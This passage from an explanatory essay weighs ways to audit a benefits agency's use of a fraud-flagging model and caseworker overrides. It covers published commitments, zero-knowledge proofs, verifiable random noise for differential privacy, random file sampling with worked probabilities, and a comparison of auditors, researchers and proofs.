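The joint totals would be useful if several agencies used the same model and could not legally pool their claims. A single agency already holds all its records, but outsiders may not believe its totals. Secret sharing would not solve this, because Frankle and colleagues trust the judges to enter true numbers. The agency would need a zero-knowledge proof that exactly 100 of its 10,000 committed records contain a "check" label and an unchecked payment. This is possible in principle, but it is a much larger calculation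 than any of the proofs Frankle and colleagues timed, and it would still count false records as true.

A proof can also cover a single recommendation. In a design by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, an authority commits to its secret rule in advance and later proves that the rule, applied to a person's data, gave the announced result. The agency could prove that model 3.2 labelled a claim "check" without showing fraudsters how the model works. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) reports that later analysis found a serious flaw in the original design that let anyone falsely accuse the authority. The version the paper examines requires a complaint to include a message signed by the authority.

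Kroll's method works for the label but not for the caseworker's decision, because deciding that a payslip looks genuine is not a calculation with fixed rules that a proof could verify.

### Proving that the noise was random

An agency that adds noise to its figures also has to show that it drew the noise at random. If it revealed the noise as proof, anyone could subtract it and recover the true count.

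*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) solves this with coin flips that neither side controls. The agency commits to a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an outsider then announces a random bit. The agency must flip its own bit if the outsider's bit is 1 and keep it if the outsider's bit is 0. The agency can't control the result because it commits before it knows the outsider's bit, and the outsider never learns the result because the agency's bit stays hidden. The agency adds up many of these results to make the noise and proves that the sum is correct.

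Strong privacy needs so many flips that the method becomes slow. With ε at 0.001, it takes more than 30 minutes to produce one figure, according to Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*. They build the noise from binary digits instead. For a count that one person can change by at most one, the digit worth 2^*i* is switched on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(2^*i* × ε))

With ε at 1, the digit worth 1 is on 27% of the time, the digit worth 2 is on 12%, and the digit worth 4 is on 2%. Together the digits form a whole number, and the difference between two such numbers has the Laplace distribution described earlier, restricted to whole numbers. Cutting ε to a tenth requires only three or four more digits, whereas the number of coin flips grows at least tenfold.

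Sun and He report that their method creates proofs between 50 and about 4 million times faster than the coin-flip method, with the largest gains when ε is small. The top figure is almost certainly based on an estimate, because they estimated any running time above about 2.8 hours. Their analysis mainly covers counts and similar sums, which are all the benefits agency would need.

To check the privacy guarantee, an auditor would have to inspect the noise software's code or require a proof, because testing the published figures is not enough. *GPM* (2025) shows that someone could plant a fault in the software that destroys the guarantee but that no practical test of the output would reveal.

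The proof also has to cover the right privacy guarantee. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists the type of noise, the privacy budget and the assumed limit on how much one person can change the figure. If the agency assumed that each person files one claim but some file four, it could generate the noise honestly and still give those people too little protection.

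Two recent papers extend these proofs to other settings. *PAC to the Future* (2026) applies them to PAC privacy, a method for calculating how much noise a particular data set needs, though the extra computation is a challenge. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) covers surveys in which people add noise to their own answers before sending them. Each person's device and the server both supply randomness, and the device proves that it used both.

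An agency that publishes only one small table a year doesn't need any of this. Before the year ends, it commits to a secret random number. Once the counts are final, it combines that number with the next national lottery draw and uses the result to round the four district figures. A confidential auditor opens the commitment and repeats the rounding. The agency needs the secret number because readers who knew all the randomness could work out more about the true counts.

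### Opening 300 files

A plain audit can detect false records that the cryptography misses. Suppose 1% of the agency's 10,000 records are false and an auditor opens 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are true is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one false record. That chance falls quickly when false records are rarer.

| False records among 10,000 | Chance that 300 random files include one |
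|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

If all 300 files are true, the auditor can be reasonably confident that fewer than about 1% of the records are false. Dozens could still be false, and the auditor would almost certainly miss the manager who changed one label.

Auditors are more likely to find false records if they sample heavily where people have the most reason to lie. Suppose caseworkers invented the reasons for ten of the 100 lenient overrides. A random sample of 300 files from the whole year would have a 26% chance of including at least one of the ten. If auditors instead sampled 25 of the 100 overrides at random, the chance would be 95%, and they would have a twelfth as many files to check.

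An auditor may draw a false record and not recognise it, because an invented reason may look good if she only reads the file. She has to compare the record with something the caseworker did not write, such as the payslip, the employer's report or the claimant's memory of what she sent. If 1% of records are false and the auditor recognises only half of the false ones she opens, her chance of catching at least one drops from 95% to about 78%.

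The agency should publish the root before the auditor chooses the files, and the auditor should choose them with random numbers that the agency cannot predict. Otherwise staff could alter the chosen files before handing them over. With the root already public, the agency has to produce each file exactly as it was, along with its 14 codes. The auditor should count any file the agency cannot produce as a failure.

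### Auditors, researchers or proofs

The agency could also let researchers study the records in a secure room, checking their identity and purpose before they enter and approving anything they take out.

| Method | Main cost | Whom the public has to trust | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published roots and witnesses | Some software and a little computing time | Enough of the witnesses | Records that somebody changed, removed or backdated |
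| Zero-knowledge proofs | Specialist engineers and an outside review of their work | The people who checked the software and, in some systems, ran the setup | Figures that do not match the committed records |
| Confidential auditor | Perhaps an hour per file, so 325 hours for both samples | The auditor's skill and independence | False records, missing decisions and wrong totals |
| Vetted researchers | Vetting, a secure room and months of work | The researchers to keep secrets, and the agency not to pick only friendly ones | Patterns that nobody had thought to ask about |

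The confidential auditor is the best value for the benefits agency. She can recount the 100 lenient overrides from the records in minutes, so the only advantage of a zero-knowledge proof of the same total would be that the public no longer had to trust her count. A zero-knowledge proof also would not have revealed the omissions in the Department of Veterans Affairs' pension letters.

A weakness of relying on an auditor is that the public cannot see her work. Outsiders have little way to judge, for example, how thorough the IMA's inquiry into DWP's advances was. The agency's auditor should therefore publish how many files she checked, how she chose them, what she compared them with and how many failed. An outside body should appoint and pay her, since an auditor who depends on the agency for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

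Researchers are better at finding problems that an auditor isn't looking for. For example, the racial pattern that Bhutta and colleagues found in mortgage overrides could be present even if every record were accurate. But researchers choose their own questions and may take years to publish, so the agency cannot rely on them for a yearly check. They also usually assume the records are accurate. Giving researchers access carries the greatest privacy risk of the four methods, because more people see more files.

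The agency should publish roots no matter who it lets in, because they cost little and stop it from showing outsiders a cleaned-up set of records. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth their cost mainly where the law or the danger of a leak keeps even a trusted auditor from seeing the files, or where several bodies each hold data that the others may not see. Secret surveillance fits these conditions much better than housing or sickness benefits do, since an auditor of benefits can read the file and telephone the claimant.
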